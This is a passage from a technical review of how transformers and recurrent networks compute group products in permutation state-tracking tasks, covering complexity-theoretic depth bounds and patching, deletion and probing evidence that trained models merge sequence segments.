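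Another drawback of looking up remainders is that the training data must include an example of each total. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity with sequences in which about half of the bits were 1s. Accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved away from half, as would be expected if the models had learned the parity of common totals but not of rare ones.

### Solvable groups and automata

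The same approach works for S4 with one more stage. Barrington's construction uses commutators, which are products of the form $xyx^{-1}y^{-1}$ and equal the identity whenever *x* and *y* commute. The commutators of S4's 24 permutations generate a group of 12, the commutators of that group generate a group of four, and the commutators of those four are all the identity. The step from 24 to 12 corresponds to tracking a parity, the step from 12 to 4 to tracking a count modulo 3, and the last four permutations to tracking two more parities. Each stage uses the results of the earlier ones to adjust the updates, and then only has to add.

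In A5, the commutators (the corrections left over when elements are reordered) generate the whole group, so counting doesn't simplify the problem even at the first stage. In S5, counting can track the parity of the permutation, but this reduces the problem only to A5, where counting doesn't help.

*Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) gives a matching rule for recurrent models in which the updates within each layer commute. These models need one layer for each commutative stage, which means two layers for S3 and three for S4. Training may still fail to find the solution. AUSSM, one of the models tested, learned to count modulo 2 and modulo 3 with a single layer. With two layers it should have been able to combine the two counts and solve S3, but it got no test sequence entirely right.

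Liu and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends the shortcut to every finite automaton that contains only solvable groups. It relies on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which breaks an automaton down into simple parts, somewhat as an integer breaks down into primes. The parts of a solvable automaton are counters modulo some number and memory units. Each input to a memory unit either overwrites the stored value or leaves it alone, so one layer can simulate the unit by fetching the most recent overwrite. The parts form a chain in which each part's input may depend on the states of earlier parts.

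The number of layers doesn't depend on *T*, but it can still be large. The bound is of order |*Q*|² log |*Q*| for an automaton with |*Q*| states. With ten states this is about 330 layers, ignoring constant factors, whereas merging handles a million updates in 20 layers. The bound on the feed-forward width includes a term $|Q|^{O(2^{|Q|})}$, which for ten states is around $10^{1024}$, again ignoring constants. The theorem guarantees that a decomposition exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

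These are worst-case figures, and particular cases can fall far below them, as S3 does. Liu and colleagues give another example, in which someone walks back and forth along a line with a wall at each end. A transformer with an extra operation for taking maximums can track the walker's position in two layers, however long the line or the sequence is.

### Using width or chain of thought instead of depth

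Making the layers wider is a poor substitute for adding more of them. Merrill and Sabharwal prove (Theorem 3) that a transformer with fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any polynomial in the input length. This also holds with padding tokens, which add positions but no steps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer would therefore need its width to grow faster than every polynomial to solve S5 at every length. They also describe the necessary growth as exponential, but they base this on a curve fitted to trained models, not on the theorem.

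Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, did prove an exponential requirement, but for a different kind of network. They studied plain feed-forward networks that read all *k* group elements at once and have a single hidden layer. To find the product, the network has to multiply *k* numbers, one from each element, but a hidden unit can only apply a function to a sum. Two numbers are easy enough:

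$$z_1 z_2 = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2 - (z_1 - z_2)^2}{4}.$$

The corresponding formula for *k* numbers uses all $2^k$ patterns of plus and minus signs. For addition modulo 6, Marchetti and colleagues' construction uses 120 hidden units for four inputs, 3,456 for eight and about 1.7 million for sixteen. A network with log₂ *k* hidden layers can instead multiply pairs in a tree, and the number of units needed for each merge doesn't depend on *k*. They built this deeper network by hand and did not show that training would find it.

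The exponential width in their result comes from having to multiply everything at once without attention, so it is not evidence that the groups themselves are hard. Addition modulo 6, for example, is commutative, and a transformer can do it in one layer because attention already sums its inputs.

A chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer, adds depth to the computation because the model feeds each token back into its first layer. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed depth can solve the S5 word problem if the number of chain-of-thought steps grows in proportion to the input's length. The model can write out the state after each update, so it has to apply only one permutation per step.

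A logarithmic number of steps isn't enough, however. By Merrill and Sabharwal's Theorem 4, such a model stays within TC0. The reason is that there are too few possible chains. If each token is one of 120 permutations and the model writes log₂ *n* of them, the number of possible chains is

$$120^{\log_2 n} = n^{\log_2 120} \approx n^{6.9},$$

which is polynomial. A circuit can check all of them in parallel. For each chain, it tests at every step whether the model would really have written that token next, and it then reads the answer off the one chain that passes. Since all the tests run at the same time, the depth stays fixed.

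A logarithmic number of extra layers, by contrast, is enough for S5, because each layer passes the next a vector at every position. Those vectors can store thousands of segment products at once, while a step of the chain passes on a single token.

In practice, even a chain of moderate length may not help. He and colleagues trained small transformers on A5 to write out the running product only at regular intervals, so each step had to multiply several permutations. These models stayed at chance, and only models that wrote out every running product solved the task.

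### Accuracy on random inputs

The conditional lower bound concerns models that are right on every input. A model could satisfy it by failing on one sequence in a billion, which would be too rare to notice. So He and colleagues ask what accuracy a TC0 circuit can reach on average, and call this the task's ceiling.

Whether a fixed number of layers is enough depends on which inputs are likely. If almost every A5 sequence contains at most three updates other than the identity, a fixed-depth circuit can find those updates by counting and then multiply them. It will nearly always be right, even though the A5 word problem as a whole remains hard.

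For uniformly random updates and long sequences, the ceilings are:

| Group | Elements | Chance | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 |
| S5 | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

A4 × Z5, which pairs an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5, is solvable. On S5, a circuit can compute the parity of the product and then guess among the 60 permutations with that parity, which makes it right twice as often as chance. On A5, it can do no better than chance. The best possible accuracy on S5 and A5 approaches these limits as sequences get longer.

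The even and odd permutations are the two quotient classes of S5. A quotient class is a set of states that a model doesn't need to tell apart to work out how the sets combine. More generally, a circuit that can track the quotient classes can reach an accuracy of 1/*m* if each class contains *m* states.

The proof for A5, which builds on 2013 work by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, shows that random sequences are as hard as any others. Take any sequence $g_1, \ldots, g_n$, draw random permutations $h_0, \ldots, h_n$ from A5, and replace each $g_i$ with $h_{i-1}^{-1} g_i h_i$. The new sequence is uniformly random, whatever the original was. When its terms are multiplied, each *h* except the first and last cancels with its inverse, so the product is $h_0^{-1}\, p\, h_n$, where *p* is the product of the original sequence.

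Anyone who knows $h_0$ and $h_n$ can therefore recover the original product. Suppose some circuit did slightly better than chance on random sequences. To solve a difficult sequence, one could randomize it in this way many times, run the circuit on each version and convert each output back into an answer for the original. With enough repetitions, even a small advantage would identify the correct answer, which would give an exact TC0 solver for A5. With S5 the method can fail, because a circuit that computes only the parity may spread its answers evenly over the 60 permutations of that parity, however often one repeats the test.

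This result needs a slightly stronger conjecture than the earlier one. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every family of TC0 circuits must fail on A5 at infinitely many input lengths. He et al. assume that every such family fails at all lengths beyond some point.

A trained model may also fail to reach an accuracy ceiling of 1. On A4 × Z5, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought reached an accuracy of only 1/4 on sequences of 128 updates. A model would get the same accuracy by computing the commutative part of the answer and guessing the rest.

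### How error falls with depth

When the state is continuous, such as the orientation of an object, a model's answer can be close to correct without being exact. Heo and colleagues worked out how the error shrinks with depth when an exact solution is impossible, again for recurrent models in which each layer's updates commute.

Suppose two small updates are given by the matrices *A* and *B*. Applying one after the other gives

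$$e^A e^B = e^{A + B + \frac{1}{2}(AB - BA) + \cdots}.$$

A layer that ignores order can compute *A* + *B* but misses the term *AB* − *BA*, which measures how much the order matters. If the updates have total size ε, the missing term is of order ε². Each layer doubles the exponent, much as each merge doubles the length of a segment, so the error with *k* layers is of order $\varepsilon^{2^k}$ (Corollary 3.6). For ε = 0.1, the error is roughly 0.01 with one layer, 0.0001 with two and 0.00000001 with three.

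For sequences of at most *T* discrete updates, log₂ *T* + 1 of these layers are enough to get the exact answer, but in the worst case the size of the state grows as $n^T/T$, where *n* is now the number of different updates. With 12 possible updates and sequences of 16, this is about $10^{16}$ numbers. Liu and colleagues' construction for five objects stores only 12 numbers at each position because its feed-forward steps multiply permutations directly, while the layers in Heo and colleagues' models have to build the effect of order out of sums.

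The error bound also holds only when ε is less than 1, and permutations are rarely such small updates. A5 is the group of rotations of a dodecahedron, and its smallest nonzero rotation is 72 degrees, or 1.26 radians, so even a single update is too large.

The general trend seems to extend beyond the proof. Heo and colleagues trained models to predict where a point on a sphere ends up after a series of these rotations. The transformers' error fell as they got deeper, although results for the deep ones varied between training runs. Two recurrent models, GLA and a version of Mamba, also improved with depth, but the gains levelled off after about six layers.

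## Patching evidence that trained models merge segments

In work presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and colleagues tested which method transformers learn from examples. They trained language models on permutation sequences, then overwrote parts of the models' activations to trace how the updates reached the answer.

For each of S3 and S5, they generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations, trained on 90% and kept 10% for analysis. The models had to output the state after every update, so each sequence supplied 100 training targets. None of these targets was the product of a segment from the middle of the sequence, so if a trained model computes such products, it learned to do so from the states alone.

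Li and colleagues mainly used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model with 160 million parameters that had already learned to predict ordinary text. They trained it on the permutation sequences for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. They also trained Pythia models of other sizes and models from the GPT-2 family, starting from either pretrained or random weights, with up to 12 orderings of the training data.

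### Following one update through the network

The main test was prefix patching, which restores the clean vectors after one chosen layer at every position up to *t*. Li and colleagues score each patch by the normalized logit difference. Suppose the clean answer's log-probability is 6 higher than the corrupted answer's in the clean run and 6 lower in the corrupted run. A patch that makes the two answers equally likely then scores 0.5.

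The clean and corrupted sequences differ only in $a_0$, so patching traces the effect of that one update through the network. Before the first layer, the runs differ only at position 0, so restoring that position is enough to recover the clean answer. In later layers, the effect of $a_0$ has spread to other positions, and a patch works only if it covers the position from which the final answer will get that effect. Each candidate algorithm moves this position to the right at a different pace.

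On a sequence of eight updates, the sequential algorithm moves the state one position per layer. After layer 3, position 3 holds $s_3$ and the final answer no longer depends on positions 0 to 2. Restoring those positions therefore has no effect, while restoring positions 0 to 3 recovers the clean answer.

In the associative algorithm, position 3 fetches $a_0a_1$ from position 1 in the second merge, and position 7 fetches the first half of the sequence from position 3 in the third. A patch therefore has to reach position 1 after one merge, position 3 after two and position 7 after three.

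A fully parallel method, such as the two-layer solution for S3, collects what it needs from all positions at once. Restoring position 0 is enough until then, and afterwards only the last position matters. The table shows the last position that a patch has to cover.

| Layers completed | Sequential | Associative | Fully parallel, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
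| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

On a grid of positions and layers, the sequential algorithm produces a diagonal boundary, the parallel algorithm an L-shaped one, and the associative algorithm an exponential curve. For S3, the parallel column applies when the new $a_0$ has the same parity as the old one. If the parity differs, the first layer already gives all the later updates the wrong sign, so the corner of the L comes one layer earlier.

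Li and colleagues describe the associative curve as repeated halving, in which the answer at position *t* depends on position *t*/2 one layer earlier and on *t*/4 the layer before that. This is only approximate. With 100 updates and fetch distances of exactly 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, position 99 fetches from position 35 in the last merge, and position 35 fetches from position 3 in the merge before. Position 3 has its final state after the second merge, so the boundary would be at positions 0, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 35 and 99, which do not form a smooth curve. With 97 updates, it would stay at position 0 through five merges, then jump to 32 and 96. Comparing such lengths would show whether a model uses fixed fetch distances, but Li and colleagues do not report this comparison.

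### Two patterns in the trained models

The patching results fell into two broad groups. In one, the boundary followed the exponential curve: in later layers, longer and longer prefixes could be patched without affecting the final answer. In the other, the curve appeared along with a region where a patch recovered only part of the answer, as Li and colleagues had predicted for models that compute parity separately. Both patterns appeared for S3 and for S5, even among runs that differed only in the order of the training data. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential triangle or of a purely L-shaped pattern.

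The absence of the triangle is not surprising, because a 12-layer model that applied one update per layer could track at most 13 updates. The largest GPT-2 model has only 48 layers, so any of these models that is accurate on 100 updates must be using a different method, regardless of the patching results.

The missing L is more informative, at least for S3. Two layers are enough for S3 at any length, but the trained Pythia-160M models still spread the computation over many of their 12 layers. There was less reason to expect an L for S5, because no fixed-depth method is known for it.

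Li and colleagues also report how often each mechanism appears across model families and sizes, but those counts are based on less direct evidence. To save time, they classified these models by how accuracy varied with sequence length after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching pattern to emerge. In the models they examined fully, patching and probing always gave the same classification.

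### Deleting parts of the sequence

Restoring clean activations shows that they are enough to recover an answer, but not that the model needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither implies the other. Li and colleagues tested whether the model needs them by replacing vectors with zeros and measuring how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared.

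In one version, they deleted every position from *t* up to the second-to-last. They kept the last position because it holds the product accumulated so far, and deleting it almost always makes the answer wrong. In the associative algorithm, the last position combines with its nearest neighbours first. With eight updates, the last position, 7, holds $a_6a_7$ after one merge, so the model no longer needs position 6. After two merges it no longer needs positions 4 and 5 either, and after three it needs only position 7. After *l* merges, the model no longer needs the $2^l - 1$ positions before the last one.

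The trained models behaved this way, tolerating exponentially longer deletions in later layers. The prefix patches can't show this because they follow only $a_0$. A model that carried the state from left to right would still need the last few updates at their original positions until the state arrived, so deleting them would ruin the answer in almost every layer.

Li and colleagues also deleted one position at a time. In the early layers, deleting any position did serious damage. The positions that mattered became sparser with depth, and by the last layers no single position before the last mattered much. The associative algorithm would also produce this pattern. With eight updates, the final answer depends on all eight positions at first, then on positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, then on 3 and 7, and finally on 7 alone. With 100 updates, the number of positions that matter would fall from 100 to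 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1.

Zeros are a crude replacement, because a layer never receives an all-zero vector in normal use. Some of the damage in the early layers may come from disrupted attention rather than a lost update. The harmless deletions are more convincing, because if the model gives the same answer after losing 30 positions, it wasn't using those positions at that layer.

### Trees in the attention weights

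If a model merges segments, its attention should reach further back with each merge. To check this, Li and colleagues drew a graph with one node for every position at every layer. They connected two nodes in successive layers if the attention weight between them passed three tests:

- The largest weight that any attention head gave the connection was above 0.95.
- The source was among the three positions to which the reading position attended most.
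- The reading position was among the ten that attended most to the source.

They then kept only the part of the graph connected to the final position at the last layer. For the three example sequences they show, this subgraph looks roughly like a tree, with wider gaps between connected positions in later layers.

The thresholds limit what such a graph can show. The weights in one head add up to 1, so a head can give more than 0.95 to only one position. A head that averages over many positions, as counting requires, would not appear in the graph. The graphs are therefore good evidence that the models fetch single items, but poor evidence that they do nothing else. The thresholds don't favour longer distances in later layers, though, so the widening gaps are a real finding.

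The trees also contain redundant and crossing edges. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, some of which help compute the answers at earlier positions. This would differ from the exact algorithm, where the nodes that feed the final position form a clean tree even though every position gets an answer. The extra edges could come from duplicated work, heads that have nothing to fetch, or less regular merging.

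Tokens with large attention weights don't always supply important information, either. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) found layers in which a token attended strongly to all other tokens except one, and the important information came from that one.

Saparov and colleagues used a more thorough method on a related problem, in which a small six-layer transformer searches for a path through a network of points. They hypothesized that the model stores the set of points reachable from each point and combines two such sets in each layer, so the sets can double in size. For each input, they changed individual attention weights to find which ones affected the answer, then tested which features of the input determined where the model attended. They used these results to reconstruct the computation step by step, and found chains of merges in the trained models but not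 in an untrained one.

However, many of the merges did not combine the largest sets available, so the sets often less than doubled in size. Saparov and colleagues explain that the model had more layers than it needed, so it did not have to merge as efficiently as possible. Overlap is also less of a problem in their task than in permutation tracking, where combining two overlapping segments applies some updates twice. Their model can combine overlapping sets of points without causing errors.

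### Other computations with the same pattern

Li and colleagues state that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm. The patches and deletions show which positions the answer depends on at each layer, but not what the vectors at those positions contain, so any two algorithms that move information along the same routes will look the same. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish.

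One algorithm in this class gathers updates without multiplying them. After two layers, position 7 would hold a list of $a_4$, $a_5$, $a_6$ and $a_7$ instead of their product. After three layers it would hold all eight updates, which it could multiply later. Its prefix curve, harmless deletions and attention trees would match those of the associative algorithm.

A model can't gather all the updates before it starts multiplying, though. Gathering 100 updates by doubling takes seven layers. Multiplying them in pairs within a single position then takes seven more feed-forward steps, and Pythia-160M doesn't have enough layers for both. Li and colleagues' probes also read the states of longer sequences at deeper layers, which suggests that the models multiply while they gather. But a model could still gather a few updates at a time before multiplying them. This is easiest for S3, where four updates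 have only 1,296 possible combinations, compared with about 207 million for S5.

Some mixture of gathering and multiplying may be unavoidable in Pythia. In GPT-2, the feed-forward step comes after attention and can immediately use what attention has fetched. In Pythia, as Li and colleagues note in an appendix, the two steps run in parallel, so the feed-forward step can't use what attention has fetched until the next layer. If the feed-forward step does the multiplying, each merge takes two layers, and 12 layers allow only six merges, enough to combine 64 updates.

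A model can do better by having attention fetch the next segment while the feed-forward step multiplies one pair of segments. Each layer's segment is then as long as the previous two combined, which gives lengths of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. At this rate, 11 layers cover 144 updates, enough for the training sequences. The curve would still be exponential, but it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 per layer instead of 2. Li and colleagues describe the growth only as exponential or roughly exponential, which fits either rate.

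Theory narrows down what a merged segment could contain. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) consider summaries that a model can merge, meaning that the summaries of two products are enough to compute the summary of their combined product. They prove that two products can share a summary only if they belong to the same quotient class. For S5, this leaves three possibilities: the summary identifies the exact permutation, its parity or nothing at all. A model that gets the full state right by merging such summaries must therefore be using exact segment products in some form. The proof assumes that the summary depends only on the product, so it doesn't rule out a list of updates. Zhang and Li caution that it doesn't cover hidden states that depend on the history in other ways.

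### Swapping one segment product

A more direct test would replace a single segment product and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. In the eight-update example from S3, position 5 holds $a_4a_5 = 132$ after the first merge. Suppose a researcher replaces its vector with one from another sequence in which $a_4a_5 = 321$. The final answer should then change from 231 to

132 · 321 · 231 = 123,

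whatever the other updates in the donor sequence were. The same swap one merge later should have no effect on the final answer, because position 7 has already fetched what it needs from position 5. In a real model, the researcher would first have to work out which layers carry out which merge.

Swapping the whole vector would confirm where the segment's information is, but it wouldn't show whether the vector stores the product or the separate elements. If the vector stored the donor's $a_4$ and $a_5$ separately, the answer would also be 123 once a later layer multiplied them. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to swap only the part of the vector that represents the product.

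One way to find that part is to group many sequences by their value of $a_4a_5$ and average the vectors at position 5 within each group. If the vector stores the two updates separately, the averages will be the same for every group, because each possible $a_4$ and $a_5$ is equally common in every group. If the averages differ, the researcher can swap only the directions in which they differ.

This is still not conclusive, because a vector can also encode the pair as a whole. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found this problem in language models doing arithmetic. Just before a model wrote the result of an addition or subtraction, probes could read arbitrary functions of the two inputs almost perfectly, so reading the correct result proved little. Merin therefore compared problems that differ only in the operation and checked whether the model's activations favoured *a* + *b* in one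 case and *a* − *b* in the other. For permutations, a similar check could compare $a_4a_5$ with $a_5a_4$. A vector that only mixes the two updates might represent both products equally well, whereas a model that merges segments has to represent only the product in the correct order.

Copies of the inputs can also make a swap look more successful than it is. In one of Merin's tests, swapping the directions that seemed to hold an intermediate result changed the model's later written result in 30% of cases. When Merin excluded the directions that held copied inputs, the figure fell to 2%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes another misleading case, in which the swapped direction combines two unrelated ones. One differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output, and the other changes the output.

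No one appears to have published a swap of this kind for segment products in a standard transformer. Li and colleagues restored whole prefixes or inserted zeros, but never gave a model a segment from a different sequence. In 2026, Marchetti and colleagues wrote that "substantially more evidence would be needed" to show that training reliably finds solutions based on associativity.

Zhang and Li made similar swaps in recurrent networks that process A5 sequences one update at a time, at a stage of training when the networks could narrow the state down to three possibilities. They replaced three to seven directions of the hidden state with those from another, donor sequence. Over the next 50 updates, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions were consistent with the donor's state. Because these networks carry a state forward from the start of the sequence, the swap tested a state, not a segment product.

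Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, tested looped transformers that follow a chain of links from a starting point. They again swapped states, replacing the activations partway through with those from a run that had the same links but a different starting point, and found that the model relied on the intermediate points it had reached.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, swapped states between permutation sequences in looped transformers. One model, trained on S4, kept 97% to 100% of the transplanted states. Another, trained on A5, kept only 2%, because later passes through the loop recomputed the states from the original input. The paper also states that standard transformers learn parallel scans, but it cites Liu and colleagues for this and does not test it with swaps. A standard transformer that still had the original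 updates in its residual stream might recompute a swapped segment product in the same way, so a failed swap would not prove that the model never computed one.

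## Where intermediate states become readable

Linear probes can partly show what the vectors at each position contain, which patching does not settle. The candidate algorithms finish computing states at different rates across the layers, so each implies a different curve of probe accuracy against depth.

### Predicted curves

The sequential algorithm computes one more state in each layer. The first state is the first update, so a probe can read it from the start. After *l* layers, a probe can read the states at positions 0 to *l*, which are a fraction (*l* + 1)/*T* of the states in a sequence of *T* updates. Li and colleagues leave out the first state and give the fraction as *l*/*T*.

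In the associative algorithm, a position has its state once its segment reaches back to the start of the sequence. After *l* merges, this is true of positions 0 to $2^l - 1$, so the fraction is $2^l/T$. For 64 updates and one merge per layer, the two algorithms compare as follows:

| Layers completed | Sequential: states readable | Associative: states readable | Associative: expected probe accuracy on S3 |
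|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 18% |
| 1 | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) | 19% |
| 2 | 3 (5%) | 4 (6%) | 22% |
| 3 | 4 (6%) | 8 (13%) | 27% |
| 4 | 5 (8%) | 16 (25%) | 38% |
| 5 | 6 (9%) | 32 (50%) | 58% |
| 6 | 7 (11%) | 64 (100%) | 100% |
| 12 | 13 (20%) | 64 (100%) | 100% |

The last column accounts for chance, since random guesses about a state in S3 are right one time in six. A fully parallel method would produce a third kind of curve, in which every state becomes readable after the same small number of layers.

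The associative curve stays low for most of its length, and half of the states become readable only in the last merge. The earlier layers still do much of the computation. After five merges, position 63 holds the product of the last 32 updates. Its state is $s_{31}$ times that product, so only one multiplication remains. If the updates are uniformly random, $s_{31}$ is equally likely to be any permutation, so the product alone gives no information about the state. A state probe at position 63 therefore stays at chance through five merges and jumps to 100% at the sixth.

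A researcher would have to probe for segment products to see the intermediate work. After five merges, a probe for the product of the last 32 updates should succeed at every position that has 32 updates to combine. Such a probe would also help rule out a model that gathers updates without multiplying them, because no linear probe can always read the product of two updates that a vector stores separately. Each update would have to add a fixed amount to the score of each possible product, whatever the other update was, which is also why a linear classifier can't compute the parity of two bits. Li and colleagues report probes only for the state and its parity.

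### Probes of models trained on permutations

In every model Li and colleagues probed, on both S3 and S5, the state probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth. This matches neither the linear rise expected from the sequential algorithm nor the early jump expected from a fully parallel one. In some of the models, a probe could read the parity of the state several layers before it could read the state itself.

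However, accuracy averaged over many positions could also rise exponentially if the states at all positions became gradually clearer at the same pace, which would not suggest merging. Li and colleagues therefore measured the probability the probe assigned to the correct final state for S3 sequences of different lengths, from 5 to 100 updates. Deeper layers encoded the final states of exponentially longer sequences. With one merge per layer, the exact algorithm would make the final state readable after three layers for 5 updates, four for 10, five for 25, six for 50 and seven for 100.

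How the state's readability grows across the earlier layers is more informative than whether it is readable at the last layer. A transformer produces its answer by applying a normalization step and then a linear map to the last layer's vector, so the output layer is almost a linear probe for the state. Any model that answers correctly will therefore have a readable state at the last layer.

A single probe that works across positions is better evidence that a model merges segments than separate probes for each position. Merging requires a common format, because the same attention and feed-forward weights have to process products from every position. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* describes separate probes for positions 32, 64 and 100 of each sequence, and cautions that success at each position does not show that the same linear readout works at all of them.

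### How the curve depends on the network and the task

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) used one probe per layer for all positions and compared transformers with other kinds of network. The models had four layers and trained on sequences of length 40. The three tasks were tracking the running parity of a bit string, tracking state in S3 with only two possible updates (a swap and a rotation), and reporting how many brackets were still open in a string with two bracket types.

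The table shows probe scores averaged over four training runs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The LSTM is an older recurrent network that carries a state from each token to the next.

| Task | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
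| S3 | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| S3 | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| S3 | LSTM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bracket depth | LSTM | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Jiang's interpretation, the state becomes readable gradually across a transformer's layers on parity and S3, but mostly at the last layer in Mamba and the recurrent networks. On bracket depth, the pattern reverses, and the state is readable almost from the first layer in the transformer but takes more layers to become readable in the other networks. Fine-tuned pretrained models showed the same contrast more clearly on parity and bracket depth because they have more layers.

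The evidence that the transformer differs from the LSTM is strong, but the evidence that it differs from Mamba is weak. On S3, the curves for Mamba and the transformer are nearly the same. On parity, the transformer's score at the third layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across the four runs, so its average lead over Mamba there could be due to chance.

Under the associative prediction, a model that merged pairs would score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 on this scale after layers one to four, because the number of updates covered doubles at each layer and reaches only 16 of 40. The transformer's scores on S3 are more than twice as high at every layer, so it must be doing more than merging pairs. With only two possible updates, five in a row have just 32 combinations, so a layer could perhaps look up the product of a short run directly.

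Mamba's score on parity roughly doubles with every layer, very close to what a scan across layers predicts. But Jiang did not test whether Mamba merges segments from layer to layer, and the same curve could have another cause, so an exponential probe curve is weak evidence by itself. Li and colleagues' case is stronger because patching and deletion experiments on the same models support the same conclusion.

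Bracket depth is easy for a transformer because it is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. Jiang found that all four attention heads in the first layer averaged almost evenly over the earlier tokens, with slightly more weight on recent ones, and that the feed-forward step then computed the depth. Parity also depends only on a count, but the model has to reduce the count modulo 2, which is harder.

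A model's training target can matter as much as its input. Jiang trained some transformers to report the bracket depth and others, on the same strings, to report the type of the innermost open bracket. After the third layer, a probe for the bracket type scored 96% in the models trained to report it and 54% in the models trained on depth, where chance was 50%. Li and colleagues trained their models to output only states, so even if the models compute segment products, their training doesn't directly reward storing those products in a form that a linear probe can read.

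### Distant tokens arrive in higher layers

In a related experiment, information from further back in the sequence arrived in later layers. Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners*, trained a 16-layer transformer on text generated by hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a visible token from each. The training data came from 8,192 of these models, each with 128 hidden states, and all of them used the same vocabulary of 16 tokens.

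Hao and colleagues measured how well each layer's vector identified the tokens 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 places back. For every distance, accuracy rose through the lower layers and then fell. For more distant tokens, accuracy peaked in higher layers and was lower overall.

A transformer can provably collect the last *L* tokens in a number of layers proportional to log *L*. In the construction that proves this, the first layer fetches the previous token, the second fetches the tokens two and three places back, and so on. The distances double as in a scan, but the construction stores the tokens side by side without composing them. It would still give the same order of accuracy peaks. The later fall in accuracy might mean that the trained model replaces the tokens with a summary, which would be closer to what a scan does, but the accuracy curves don't show what that summary is.

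Layers can match merges more closely when the order of merging is fixed. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes three-layer transformers trained on sequences with a hidden tree structure. When every sequence had the same tree, the information for the best possible prediction at stage *k* was already available after layer *k*. When the tree varied between sequences, the models organized the computation very differently. A scan over permutations is like the first case, because the positions alone determine which segments to join.

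### Readable information and used information

These probes can read a state from a model, but none of them shows that the model uses it. The common follow-up test is to delete the direction that a probe found and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. Jiang shows that this test can wrongly suggest either that the model uses the state or that it doesn't, because deleting one direction usually leaves the information in place.

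Suppose the model stores the same bit *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new probe can read *y* perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers also read the first coordinate, and stays the same if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs *y*, because the second coordinate still holds it.

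Jiang therefore recommends fitting a new probe after the deletion to check whether the information is gone. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases, which covered 15 combinations of task and architecture with four training runs each.

Iterative nullspace projection allows a better test because it removes the information more thoroughly. It fits a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe beats chance. The researcher then deletes all of these directions from the running model at once. Removing many directions can damage the model whatever they contain, so Jiang also deleted equally large sets of random directions.

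For the four-layer transformers on S3, this meant deleting about 96 of the 128 available directions. Afterwards, a new probe scored 19%, against 17% for chance, and the models lost 97% of their advantage over chance. They lost only 4% when the same number of random directions were deleted. Deleting a single direction had never made any architecture lose more than 4.9% on parity or S3.

Jiang ran the same test on two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity. The deletion removed 0.71 of Pythia-160M's advantage over chance and 0.89 of Mamba-130M's, while random deletions of the same size removed less than 0.03. In half of these runs, though, Jiang reached the limit of 256 directions before the probes fell to chance. Across all the runs, new probes scored 54% on average for Pythia and 64% for Mamba, where chance is 50%, so a complete deletion might have removed more of the advantage. The results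 also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia.

But these deletions were all at or near the top of the network, where parity and S3 states first became fully readable. This was the last layer in the small transformers and one of the last three in the pretrained models. The output comes directly from the last layer's vector, so the model certainly needs the state there. Deleting one direction still had almost no effect, which makes the experiment a good check on the method. It doesn't show whether models use the states that are readable halfway up, which is the more important question for a scan.

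A linear probe can also fail to find information that is present. After Jiang deleted 23 directions at the last layer of one of the small Mamba models, a new linear probe for parity scored 51%, but the model still solved the task. No later layer could have got the answer from elsewhere, so the vector must still have contained the parity in a form that the probe couldn't read.

Jiang also compared the layer where a probe reads best with the layer where deleting the probe's direction does most damage. On bracket depth, the two were several layers apart in all three pretrained models:

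| Model | Layers | Most readable layer | Most damaging layer | Accuracy lost at the most readable layer | Accuracy lost at the most damaging layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
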